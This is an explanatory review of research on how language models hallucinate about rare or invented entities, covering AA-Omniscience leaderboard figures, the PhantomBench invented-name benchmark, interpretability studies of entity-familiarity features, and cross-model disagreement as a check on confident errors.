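In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to BB.LV's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar accuracy of 55% but a hallucination rate of only about 50%, according to the test's leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. GPT-5.5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 23%.

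Equal accuracy doesn't quite mean equal knowledge, because a lucky guess counts as correct. Suppose a model guesses on a share $g$ of the questions it can't answer from memory, and a share $h$ of those guesses are right. Its hallucination rate is then

$$H = \frac{g(1-h)}{1-gh}$$

If one guess in ten is right, GPT-5.5 must have guessed on about 87% of the questions it couldn't answer and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 53%. Without the lucky guesses, both would have an accuracy of about 53%. Neither luck nor the amount each model knows can therefore explain why GPT-5.5 guessed more often.

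Two successive Google models are another example. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, while accuracy fell by only one point, from 56% to 55%. Wrong answers fell from roughly 39% of all questions to 23%. If the two models knew the same facts, about one in 17 of the answers that the newer model withheld would have been right. (The published figures are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from none to one in nine.) That is a small loss compared with the effect of the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues applied to Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA, which lowered accuracy by 10 points while removing 19 points of wrong answers. However,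 the newer Gemini model may also have learned extra facts, which would hide part of the accuracy it lost by withholding answers.

Models that have learned about equally much from similar web text clearly differ in how often they abstain, so the corpus alone doesn't determine when a model abstains. The most likely reason for the difference is post-training, in which developers can teach a model to abstain. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of post-training, though, because the models also differ in other ways, such as how long they reason before answering.

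A model's developer is also not a reliable guide to how often it will guess. When the test launched, Anthropic's Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates, and Artificial Analysis described OpenAI's and Google's models as more accurate but less cautious, but this pattern soon changed. All the rates below come from version 1 of the test.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
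| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 88% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 50% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 64% | Grok 4.20: 22% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 81% | GPT-5.5: 86% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 36% | Claude Opus 5: 50% |

Grok 4.20's rate was a record low in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, even though the model was well behind the leaders in general ability. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports the rise in Anthropic's rate, which may be larger than the table shows. The leaderboard of 18 August gave Claude Opus 5 an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37 at its highest effort setting, so Artificial Analysis must have marked it wrong on about 24% of questions, or 62% of those it did not answer correctly. The 62% and the table's figure may refer to different settings, and Artificial Analysis also updated its grading on 6 August.

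### The standing in November 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. A different model now marks the answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, so a change in score between them is not evidence that models have become better or worse. Most models scored lower on version 1.1, but Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46.

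On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate. The exact figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the approximate ones are derived from them.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
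|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | below about 49% | 4% | 2% to 4% | 46 or less |

For Fable 5.1, subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, and dividing that by the 32% of questions it missed gives 69%. Rounding makes this uncertain by about 4 points either way. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the calculation runs in the other direction. If $N$ is the net score and $H$ the hallucination rate as a fraction, the accuracy is

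$$c = \frac{N + 100H}{1 + H} = \frac{54 + 11}{1.11} \approx 59$$

The order of the top models depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point instead of a full one. With that change, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 56 and Fable 5.1 about 57, which is nearly level. A user who can easily check an answer might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, but someone who can't would do better with Gemini 4 Carbon.

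Fable 5.1's high hallucination rate also makes it look more error-prone than it is. On version 1 it gave wrong answers to about 24% of all questions, hardly more than the 22% for Claude 4.5 Haiku a year earlier. Its hallucination rate was about 73%, compared with 26% for Haiku, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, which were 33% of the total for Fable 5.1 and 84% for Haiku. Faulty answer keys explain little of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Carbon. If 2% of the current questions had a wrong key and Fable 5.1 answered them all correctly, correcting the keys would lower its hallucination rate only from about 69% to 67%.

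A very low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either, because a model can achieve one by abstaining on nearly everything. In early September the lowest rate on version 1 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that Artificial Analysis lists nowhere near the top for accuracy or net score.

The November standing is already somewhat out of date. Artificial Analysis has since reported on newer models, including Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra.

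### Abstention in longer answers

AA-Omniscience makes abstaining easy by asking for a single short answer and inviting the model to abstain. HalluHard is closer to ordinary use. It starts from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and another model adds two follow-up questions to each. It then checks whether the sources cited by the tested model exist and support its claims.

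Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 53.8%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Claude Haiku did worse than the larger Claude models, at 79.5%, although Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on AA-Omniscience when that benchmark launched. These results are compatible because AA-Omniscience rewards a model that knows little for abstaining, whereas a conversation requires detailed answers with many claims, and a small model can get more of them wrong. A low rate on AA-Omniscience doesn't guarantee that a model will be equally cautious when asked for an explanation.

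### Two models on the same question

As with SimpleQA, the published totals for each model don't show whether two models guess on the same questions.

Two models can't share more wrong answers than the more cautious one gives, so Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 can give the same wrong answer on at most about 5% of questions. The worst case for a user who relies on their agreement is that they reach this limit and otherwise miss entirely different questions. Both would then be right on about 31% of questions, and the answers they agreed on would be right 87% of the time.

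The worst case is much worse for two models with GPT-5.5's figures. They could both be right on 51% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 37%, so when they agreed, they would be right only 58% of the time. Real pairs probably do better, but the comparison shows that one cautious model is enough to make agreement more trustworthy. The other model can guess any number of times, because its guesses only matter when the cautious model gives the same answer.

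These percentages can't be applied directly to rare entities, because AA-Omniscience doesn't sort its questions by how often their subjects appear in training text. Some questions concern obscure things, such as which county contained a 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. Others ask for an obscure detail of something well known, such as which version of the Python library NumPy introduced a minor feature. A specialist question can also have an answer that appears in thousands of textbooks. Models would probably be less accurate on questions only about rare entities, which would give them more chances to guess, but their hallucination rate could rise or fall. A model might recognise that a name is unfamiliar and abstain more often, or it might answer from a common association.

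The rate also doesn't distinguish guesses that change between attempts from mistakes the model repeats every time, because Artificial Analysis asks each model each question only once. For a better test, researchers could use the 600 questions published at launch. They could ask several models each question repeatedly, count the documents relevant to each question in an open corpus, and check whether models abstain more often when there are fewer documents and whether the remaining wrong answers match.

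## How models respond to names that do not exist

Measuring how often a model fabricates answers about rare entities requires knowing the true answers, which can be hard to find. Invented names avoid this problem because any specific claim a model makes about something that doesn't exist must be false. *HalluLens* (2025) mixes existing names into new ones, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and asks models about them. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) uses 62,411 invented names for medical conditions, scientific and legal terms, events, places and creative works.

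### How PhantomBench makes its names

The software invents a term by replacing half of the words in a real one, such as "nuclear chemistry". The replacements are either real words from other terms or blends of two, such as "entermolecule", from "enteric" and "macromolecule". It invents entity names by attaching a rarer element, such as "Wagner", to a phrase that recurs in many real names, such as "Battle for". These names include the Battle for Wagner, the Dock Hill miners' strike and the Delta Air train crash.

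Jung and Gonen then searched for each name in a 2.3-trillion-token version of Dolma, using four styles of capitalisation, and discarded any that appeared. Their zero counts are more reliable than those of Kandpal and colleagues, which usually meant that the software had missed a name. A remaining name could still belong to something real if it was named after 2023 or is missing from Dolma.

A phrase can make sense even if it never appears in a corpus. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis", and because levamisole is a real drug, a model can reasonably explain the term as skin inflammation caused by levamisole. PhantomBench counts this answer as an abstention if the model presents it as a guess from the parts of the name, but as a fabrication if the model states it as fact. Questions about what a name means may therefore overstate how often models fabricate. Questions about dates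 and places are a better test because a model can't infer a year from the words in a name.

The classification can also wrongly count a response as an abstention. For example, if a model responds that something "was not released at a certain point", this counts as an abstention, even though it implies that the thing exists.

### How often models fabricate

Jung and Gonen asked six open models whether each named thing exists, what it means or is, and when and where it originated or took place. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the model abstained in each response. In a check on 120 responses, it agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. The hallucination rate here is the share of all responses in which the model did not abstain, and the averages weight the 17 categories of names equally.

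| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |
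| All six | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 25.1% |

Gemma 3 fabricated answers ten times as often as Llama 3.1 and accounts for much of the overall average. Without Gemma 3, the average fabrication rate would be 10% for the question about existence and 23% for the question about meaning.

All six models fabricated more often when asked what something is than when asked whether it exists. The contrast was sharper in GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. At its low reasoning setting, it accepted the existence of only 5% of the invented entities but gave a location for 80% of them. The model seems to accept a question's assumption that the entity exists. A low rate on the existence question does not prove knowledge, because a model that always answered "no" would score 0%.

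Larger models were not reliably better. Averaged over the four questions and two samples of names, one of terms and one of entities, the rate for Qwen 3 fell from 21% at 1.7 billion parameters to 7% at 14 billion, then rose to 18% at 32 billion. For Llama 3, which was tested at only two sizes, the rate rose from 8% at 8 billion parameters to 22% at 70 billion. The rise may occur because larger models have learned about more real things with similar names, which makes an invented name look more familiar. Differences in post-training could also explain it.

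These models are mostly small and none is recent, but newer ones make a related mistake. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of made-up names. These figures are not comparable with PhantomBench's, because claiming to recognise a name is different from inventing a biography.

### The cost of caution

A model could score perfectly on PhantomBench by abstaining on every question. Jung and Gonen therefore also asked models about common concepts, which appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Most models abstained much more often on invented names than on common concepts. But the three models that abstained most on invented names (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more than the others on common concepts. Their low hallucination rates therefore come partly from abstaining more in general.

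Some of those abstentions were reasonable. In many, the model treated the concept as real but responded that the question did not apply to it, for example because a term had no clear date of origin. A model that rarely gives dates for anything will also rarely give them for invented things, which may help explain Llama 3.1's rate of 1.4%.

A model can abstain and still state something false. The researchers read 64 abstentions and found that 11 (17%) contained false information about something related.

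### Whether invented names can stand in for rare ones

Jung and Gonen propose that models' behaviour on invented names can serve as a proxy for their behaviour on rare ones. For the rare names, they selected real concepts that appear between 1 and 15 times in Dolma. They measured abstention rates in 64 settings, one for each combination of eight models, four questions and two kinds of name. Abstention rates on invented names correlated with those on rare names at 0.755, compared with 0.322 for common names.

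This supports a limited version of the claim, which is that a model that often abstains on invented names probably also abstains often on rare ones. PhantomBench is therefore useful for comparing how cautious models are. But the 64 settings come from only eight models, so they are weaker evidence than 64 separate models would be.

The correlation also doesn't show that the rates are equal. If every model abstained exactly 30 percentage points less often on rare names than on invented ones, the correlation would still be 1. The proxy concerns how often models answer rather than how often they are wrong, because answers about rare concepts, unlike answers about invented ones, may be right.

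These results don't show whether different models fabricate about the same names. Each setting reports one rate for about a thousand names, so two models with equal rates could have fabricated about entirely different ones. The published rates guarantee overlap only when two models' rates add up to more than 100%. When asked what something is, Gemma 3 fabricated on 87% of names and Mistral on 51%, so they must have fabricated on at least 37% of the same names. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, at 14% and 11%, may have had none in common.

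In one published example, researchers asked three models where the Delta Air train crash happened. Gemma 3 placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Mistral called it "not a widely known aviation incident" and then described a collision involving a shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. Qwen 3 responded that no such event seemed to be documented, but added that a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane. The three places differ, but the researchers chose this example to illustrate fabrication, so it isn't evidence of how often models agree.

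How often two models both fabricate probably depends heavily on which models they are. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that one group of models often refused to answer questions about real people, while another never refused and always produced a confident biography. If two models from the second group don't know a person, both will therefore give confident wrong answers, though their errors may not match.

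### Internal signals of familiarity

A model can abstain on the right names only if its internal activity distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a signal that does this in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B, all of which are now old.

Each layer of a model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite this list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, drawn from many thousands. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers asked a model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group but not the other.

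One feature was active on known entities of all four types, such as the film *12 Angry Men*, and another was active on unknown ones, such as the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*. The labels "known" and "unknown" depend on whether the model could state the facts about an entity, so "unknown" may include entities whose facts the model had encoded but failed to recall.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added one of them to the model's internal state, an intervention called steering:

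$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers at a given token, $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the small chat version of Gemma 2 refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but adding the known-entity feature made it invent an answer.

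The features may act partly through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Some parts of Gemma 2 extract facts about an entity from its name, and they attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known names.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. According to the paper, features that promote "can't answer" responses are active by default when a user asks a question, and other features suppress them if the model recognises the name. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him, but it answered "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan.

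When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features for Michael Jordan, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Underspecified". Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

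### Later tests of the signal

Strong steering can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally rely on the feature. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this for the two Gemma 2 features. They reproduced the original effect: steering raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the unknown-entity feature to a high value that it reaches on ordinary questions, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

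In another test, they paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied a feature's value from one to the other. If $Y$ is the abstention rate, the share of the normal difference that the feature carries is

$$\rho = \frac{Y_{\text{known, with copied value}} - Y_{\text{known}}}{Y_{\text{unknown}} - Y_{\text{known}}}$$

The normal difference was 27.7 points. Copying the unknown-entity feature accounted for 12% of it, or about 3 points, and copying the known-entity feature accounted for 5%. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

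The signal may be spread over more of the model's activity than one feature captures. Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the difference between the model's average states for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the direction's value from questions about unknown entities to questions about known ones reproduced 89% of the normal difference between the two, but the reverse copy removed only 7% of it. The direction could make the model abstain but was hardly needed for abstention, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma 2, the first copy reproduced only 27% of the difference, while the reverse copy removed 61%.

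In their test with alternative names, the model answered questions 11 points more accurately when given an entity's common name instead of a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Copying the model's whole internal state at the end of the name from the common-name prompt to the alias prompt recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. The feature may track familiarity without doing much to help the model recall facts.

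A model can also answer a question even when its internal activity indicates that a name is unfamiliar. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a preprint from the company Alomana, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on Gemma 2's internal activity. The classifier separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia, without error. Gemma 2 still fabricated answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. The small set of questions and the obviously invented names may partly explain the perfect score. The signal was graded, though, and also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly.

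In a more extreme case, the Polish Bielik models almost never decline to answer and fluently write biographies of invented athletes, even though their internal activity distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names very well. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) attributes this failure to decline to how developers tuned the models. The paper also finds that the internal signal tracks familiarity rather than existence, so obscure real entities and invented ones get similar scores. This gives some support to using invented names as stand-ins for rare ones, though the evidence concerns the models' internal activity, not how often they abstain. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering a model's internal activity can suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

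If the familiarity signal is generally separate from the tendency to abstain, training on similar text could make the same names unfamiliar to two models, while differences in post-training could lead one to abstain and the other to fabricate an answer. That would fit the wide range of hallucination rates in PhantomBench, although Jung and Gonen did not examine the models' internal activity.

### Familiar names with unfamiliar facts

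When a model recognises someone but can't recall the fact in question, a signal that responds to the name can mislead it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their own team, the model declined to answer.

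The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. Suppressing them strongly enough in the question about Karpathy made the model decline to answer. This suggests that recognising his name had switched off the default refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a paper of his. Once it had started to answer, it gave a plausible title.

If familiarity works this way in general, confident errors may be most common for entities that are neither famous nor completely unknown. In a hypothetical example, a model is asked 100 questions about each of three groups of people. It answers 10 questions about invented people, all wrongly; 50 about slightly known people, 30 of them wrongly; and 98 about famous people, 5 of them wrongly. A test with invented names could therefore underestimate confident errors about rare people whose names a model partly recognises.

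Another model could also easily make the same error about Karpathy. The paper is among the best known in deep learning, so any model that associates Karpathy with the field but can't recall his work might give the same title. A model has no such association when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, so two models could more easily guess differently.

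## Whether one model's confident error is confident in another

A user can expose a model's error by asking again if the model gives a different wrong answer each time. But if it repeats the same wrong answer, asking again only makes the error look more credible. The user then needs another check, such as asking a second model, which fails if that model repeats the same error.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, counted how many of a model's errors are repeated. They tested four models. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B write one token after another, while LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B are diffusion models, which start from a blank response and fill in its tokens over many steps. The questions came from TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA, where most questions combine two facts. Each model answered each question three times, and the researchers counted an error only if none of the three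 responses contained a correct answer.

They then grouped answers that had at least half of their distinct words in common. If the largest group contains $n$ of the three answers, the error counts as repeated when

$$\frac{n}{3} > \frac{1}{2}$$

so two matching answers are enough. LLaDA, for example, answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays. Asked who composed *The Mission*, it answered "various", James Horner and The Doors, which is a varying error.

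Matching by shared words can count different answers as the same. "He was born in London" and "He was born in Paris" would match because they share four of their six distinct words. The researchers therefore also used a stricter rule, under which two answers match only if a language program classifies each as implying the other. This rule probably misses some real matches because it compares whole sentences, so a sentence that gives the same answer but adds a date would not match.

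| Model | Repeated share of errors, by shared words | Repeated share of errors, by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 65–77% | 20–44% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59–77% | 23–42% |
| Llama 3.1 | 62–67% | 37–56% |
| Dream | 16–30% | 7–20% |

The ranges cover the three question sets. The stricter rule preserves the order of the models on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but, contrary to the paper's claim, not on PopQA, where LLaDA drops from 65% to 20% and from first place to third. Dream has the smallest share under either rule.

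Models in this study can also repeat an error without being confident in it. If a model guesses at random among five sports, at least two of its three answers will match 52% of the time. When the researchers sorted LLaDA's errors using 18 answers per question instead of three, about a fifth of them moved to a different category. Some repeated errors are abstentions rather than false answers. In the published example for Llama, the model was asked about the religion of St George's Cathedral and responded three times that it could not determine which cathedral was meant. Such abstentions were rare for LLaDA and Dream, but the paper gives no figure for Llama or Qwen.

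### Why repeated errors are harder to detect

Darshan and colleagues tested how well disagreement between a model's three answers warns of an error. They used the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They found an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 for errors that varied between the answers and 0.34 to 0.55 for errors the model repeated.

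As they point out, this result is largely circular. Errors selected for agreement will inevitably score low on disagreement. If all three answers match, no pair disagrees; if two match, two of the three pairs disagree; and if none match, all three pairs do. The disagreement score is therefore almost the same quantity as the one used to sort the errors, and the correlation between the two had a magnitude of 0.94 to 1.00.

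The researchers tried several tests that are less circular:

- **Comparing whole responses.** They kept the sorting but scored how much the full responses differed in wording or meaning. The gap in AUROC shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set. This only partly solves the problem, because responses that give the same answer also tend to resemble each other.
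- **Separating the samples.** For 50 questions from each set, they sorted LLaDA's errors with nine answers and scored them with nine others. The gap in wording was 0.31 on TriviaQA and 0.14 on HotpotQA, but only 0.07 on PopQA, where the gap in meaning nearly vanished.
- **Using a single response.** A diffusion model's confidence in each token changes as it fills in the response. A classifier that used only this history still did worse on repeated errors. The gap was statistically significant on all three question sets for LLaDA, and only on PopQA for Dream.

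The last test is the most convincing because it does not compare responses with one another. It also shows that repeated errors can be partly detected, since the classifier's AUROC for them was between 0.60 and 0.79. LLaDA's plain confidence, by contrast, did not help distinguish right from wrong, averaging 96.4% for correct PopQA answers and 96.5% for wrong ones.

### The same questions in two models

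Darshan and colleagues gave 600 of the questions to both LLaDA and Dream. The table shows how many questions fell into each combination. "Right" means that at least one of the three answers was correct.

| | Dream right | Dream repeats an error | Dream's errors vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA right | 194 | 9 | 16 |
| LLaDA repeats an error | 27 | 67 | 181 |
| LLaDA's errors vary | 7 | 17 | 82 |

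Both models failed on 347 questions, and exactly one failed on another 59. That gives a correlation of 0.79 between their failures, far above the 0.09 that BLOOM's accuracy curve would produce and higher than for any of the related pairs in HalluScore. The correlation may be high partly because a question counts as a failure only after three wrong answers, which excludes many chance errors. Faulty answer keys would also raise it. The table pools the three question sets, so it doesn't show how strongly failures are correlated on PopQA alone.

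On 198 of the 347 gaps that LLaDA and Dream share, one model repeated an error and the other's errors varied. LLaDA was the model that repeated its error in 181 of these cases, and Dream in 17. The researchers conclude that the question alone doesn't determine whether an error is repeated. However, their significance test compares the 181 with the 17, so it mainly shows that Dream repeats its errors less often. LLaDA repeated its error on 248 of the shared gaps and Dream on only 84, so the two models had to differ on at least 164.

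Dream was slightly more likely to repeat an error when LLaDA did. Both models repeated an error on 67 questions, compared with about 60 expected if the two were unrelated, and the correlation is only 0.10. Sorting questions by three answers each is noisy, which weakens any correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger. Still, for this pair of models, a repeated error in one is a weak predictor of a repeated error in the other.

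The paper doesn't report how often the two models gave the same wrong answer on the 67 questions. Even if they always did, those questions would make up only 19% of the shared gaps. But a model whose errors vary can still match another's mistake by chance. When asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* all three times, while Dream answered *Bleak House* once and gave two other wrong titles. A user who checked LLaDA's answer by asking Dream once could easily have seen the two agree.

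Rarity doesn't obviously explain which errors are repeated. The researchers tested whether the popularity of a question's subject in PopQA predicts a repeated error and found an AUROC of 0.41, slightly below chance. They didn't test a more direct measure of rarity, such as the number of relevant documents.

### Measuring a second model's surprise

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a check in which the second model reads the first model's answer but writes nothing. Let $x$ be the question, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the answer and $p_v$ the probabilities that the second model assigns. Cross-model perplexity is

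$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

For a one-token answer, this is simply one divided by its probability. An answer that the second model considers 50% likely scores 2, and one that it considers 1% likely scores 100. A high score is a warning. The other measure, cross-model entropy, ignores which token the first model chose and measures how uncertain the second model is at each position:

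$$\text{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p_v(w \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \log p_v(w \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $w$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. The obvious comparison is the same entropy calculated from the first model's own probabilities. A confident error has low entropy in the model that makes it, so this baseline should miss it.

The study forms pairs from seven models that have between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions from TriviaQA (with and without a supporting passage), MMLU (the 57-subject exam used for the HELM results), and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

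| Question set | First model's own entropy | CMP | CME |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |

The figures are average AUROCs over 14 or 15 pairs of models. Neither measure outperforms the model's own uncertainty on closed-book TriviaQA, the test closest to recalling facts about entities, contrary to the abstract's claim that both do so across the benchmarks. The large gain is on MMLU, where the answer is one of four letters.

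Methods that need more computation did better than CMP on the closed-book questions. Among pairs of models whose accuracies differ by more than five points, CMP had an average AUROC of 0.761. Having the second model write its own answer and checking whether the two answers match gave 0.789. Sampling ten answers from the first model alone and measuring how much their meanings vary gave 0.804, so on these trivia questions, using a second model was no better than sampling more answers from the first.

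In every pair, the second model was also at least as accurate as the first. A user with access to both could therefore have used the second model's answer instead, though reading an answer takes less compute than writing one.

CMP responds much more strongly to errors that the second model would not make than to shared errors, a difference that the averages hide. When Llama 3 8B answered TriviaQA questions and Qwen2.5 7B read the answers, the average CMP was 97 if both models were right and about 46,000 if only Llama was wrong. The second figure is 18 times the average for all other outcomes, including those where both models were wrong. Llama's own entropy rose by a factor of only 1.6.

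On TriviaQA, CMP also worked better the more the second model exceeded the first in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.63, but there was no such relationship on MMLU. This suggests that CMP is informative on an open question only if the second model can answer it.

Gorbett and Jana give a case in which the method fails. When Qwen2.5 read answers that Mistral 7B had written with a supporting passage, the AUROC of CMP was 0.42, worse than chance, while that of Mistral's own entropy was 0.85. They attribute the failure to the two models sharing knowledge gaps or having nearly equal accuracy. It is at least as likely that the problem is perplexity's sensitivity to unusual wording, a weakness the paper acknowledges, because perplexity calculated from Mistral's own probabilities, without a second model, did even worse, at 0.30.

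### Comparing what several models write

Most companies don't give users the full set of probabilities that CMP and CME require. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use only the models' written responses. A separate program gives each pair of responses a similarity score, with 1 for the same meaning. Let $\bar{s}_{\text{own}}$ be the average similarity among one model's responses to a question, and $\bar{s}_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its responses and those of other models. Then

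$$\text{AU} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{own}} \qquad \text{EU} = \bar{s}_{\text{own}} - \bar{s}_{\text{cross}} \qquad \text{TU} = \text{AU} + \text{EU} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{cross}}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) measures how much a model's own responses vary. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) measures how much less the model agrees with other models than with itself. Total uncertainty is the sum of the two. In that sum $\bar{s}_{\text{own}}$ cancels, which leaves the average difference between this model's responses and the others'.

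Suppose a model always answers "baseball" to the question about Masahito Noto, and that the similarity between two answers is 1 if they name the same sport and 0 otherwise. AU is 0, so the model looks certain if judged only by its own consistency. If the other models always answer "cricket", EU and TU are both 1, and the error is detectable even though no model has given the right answer. If the other models also answer "baseball", all three scores are 0.

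The researchers tested five models, each from a different developer and with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on the first 100 questions of each of ten data sets. To keep the comparison fair, they calculated AU from ten responses by one model and TU from two responses by each of the five.

| Question set | AUROC of AU | AUROC of TU |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.73 |
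| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| SimpleQA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The first three rows are averages over the five models. TU improved on AU in all of them, unlike in the closed-book results for CMP and CME. Among the 5% of responses with the lowest AU, the wrong ones had higher EU than the right ones, so comparing models exposed some errors that a model repeated consistently. However, EU alone was poor at separating wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 on TriviaQA and 0.53 on Natural Questions.

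More attempts by one model were not a substitute. In a further test on TriviaQA, going from 5 to 20 responses raised the AUROC of AU by only 1 to 6 points, to between 0.71 and 0.84. A single response from each of the five models gave 0.84 to 0.93. (The scores for TU in this test are higher than in the main results for the same models, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

The method depends on models agreeing when they are right and giving different answers when they are wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues found that EU worked best on datasets where the models answered the same questions correctly. They warn that it can understate uncertainty if the models have similar pretraining data. This is a serious limitation here because they say their own five models were likely trained on overlapping or similar data.

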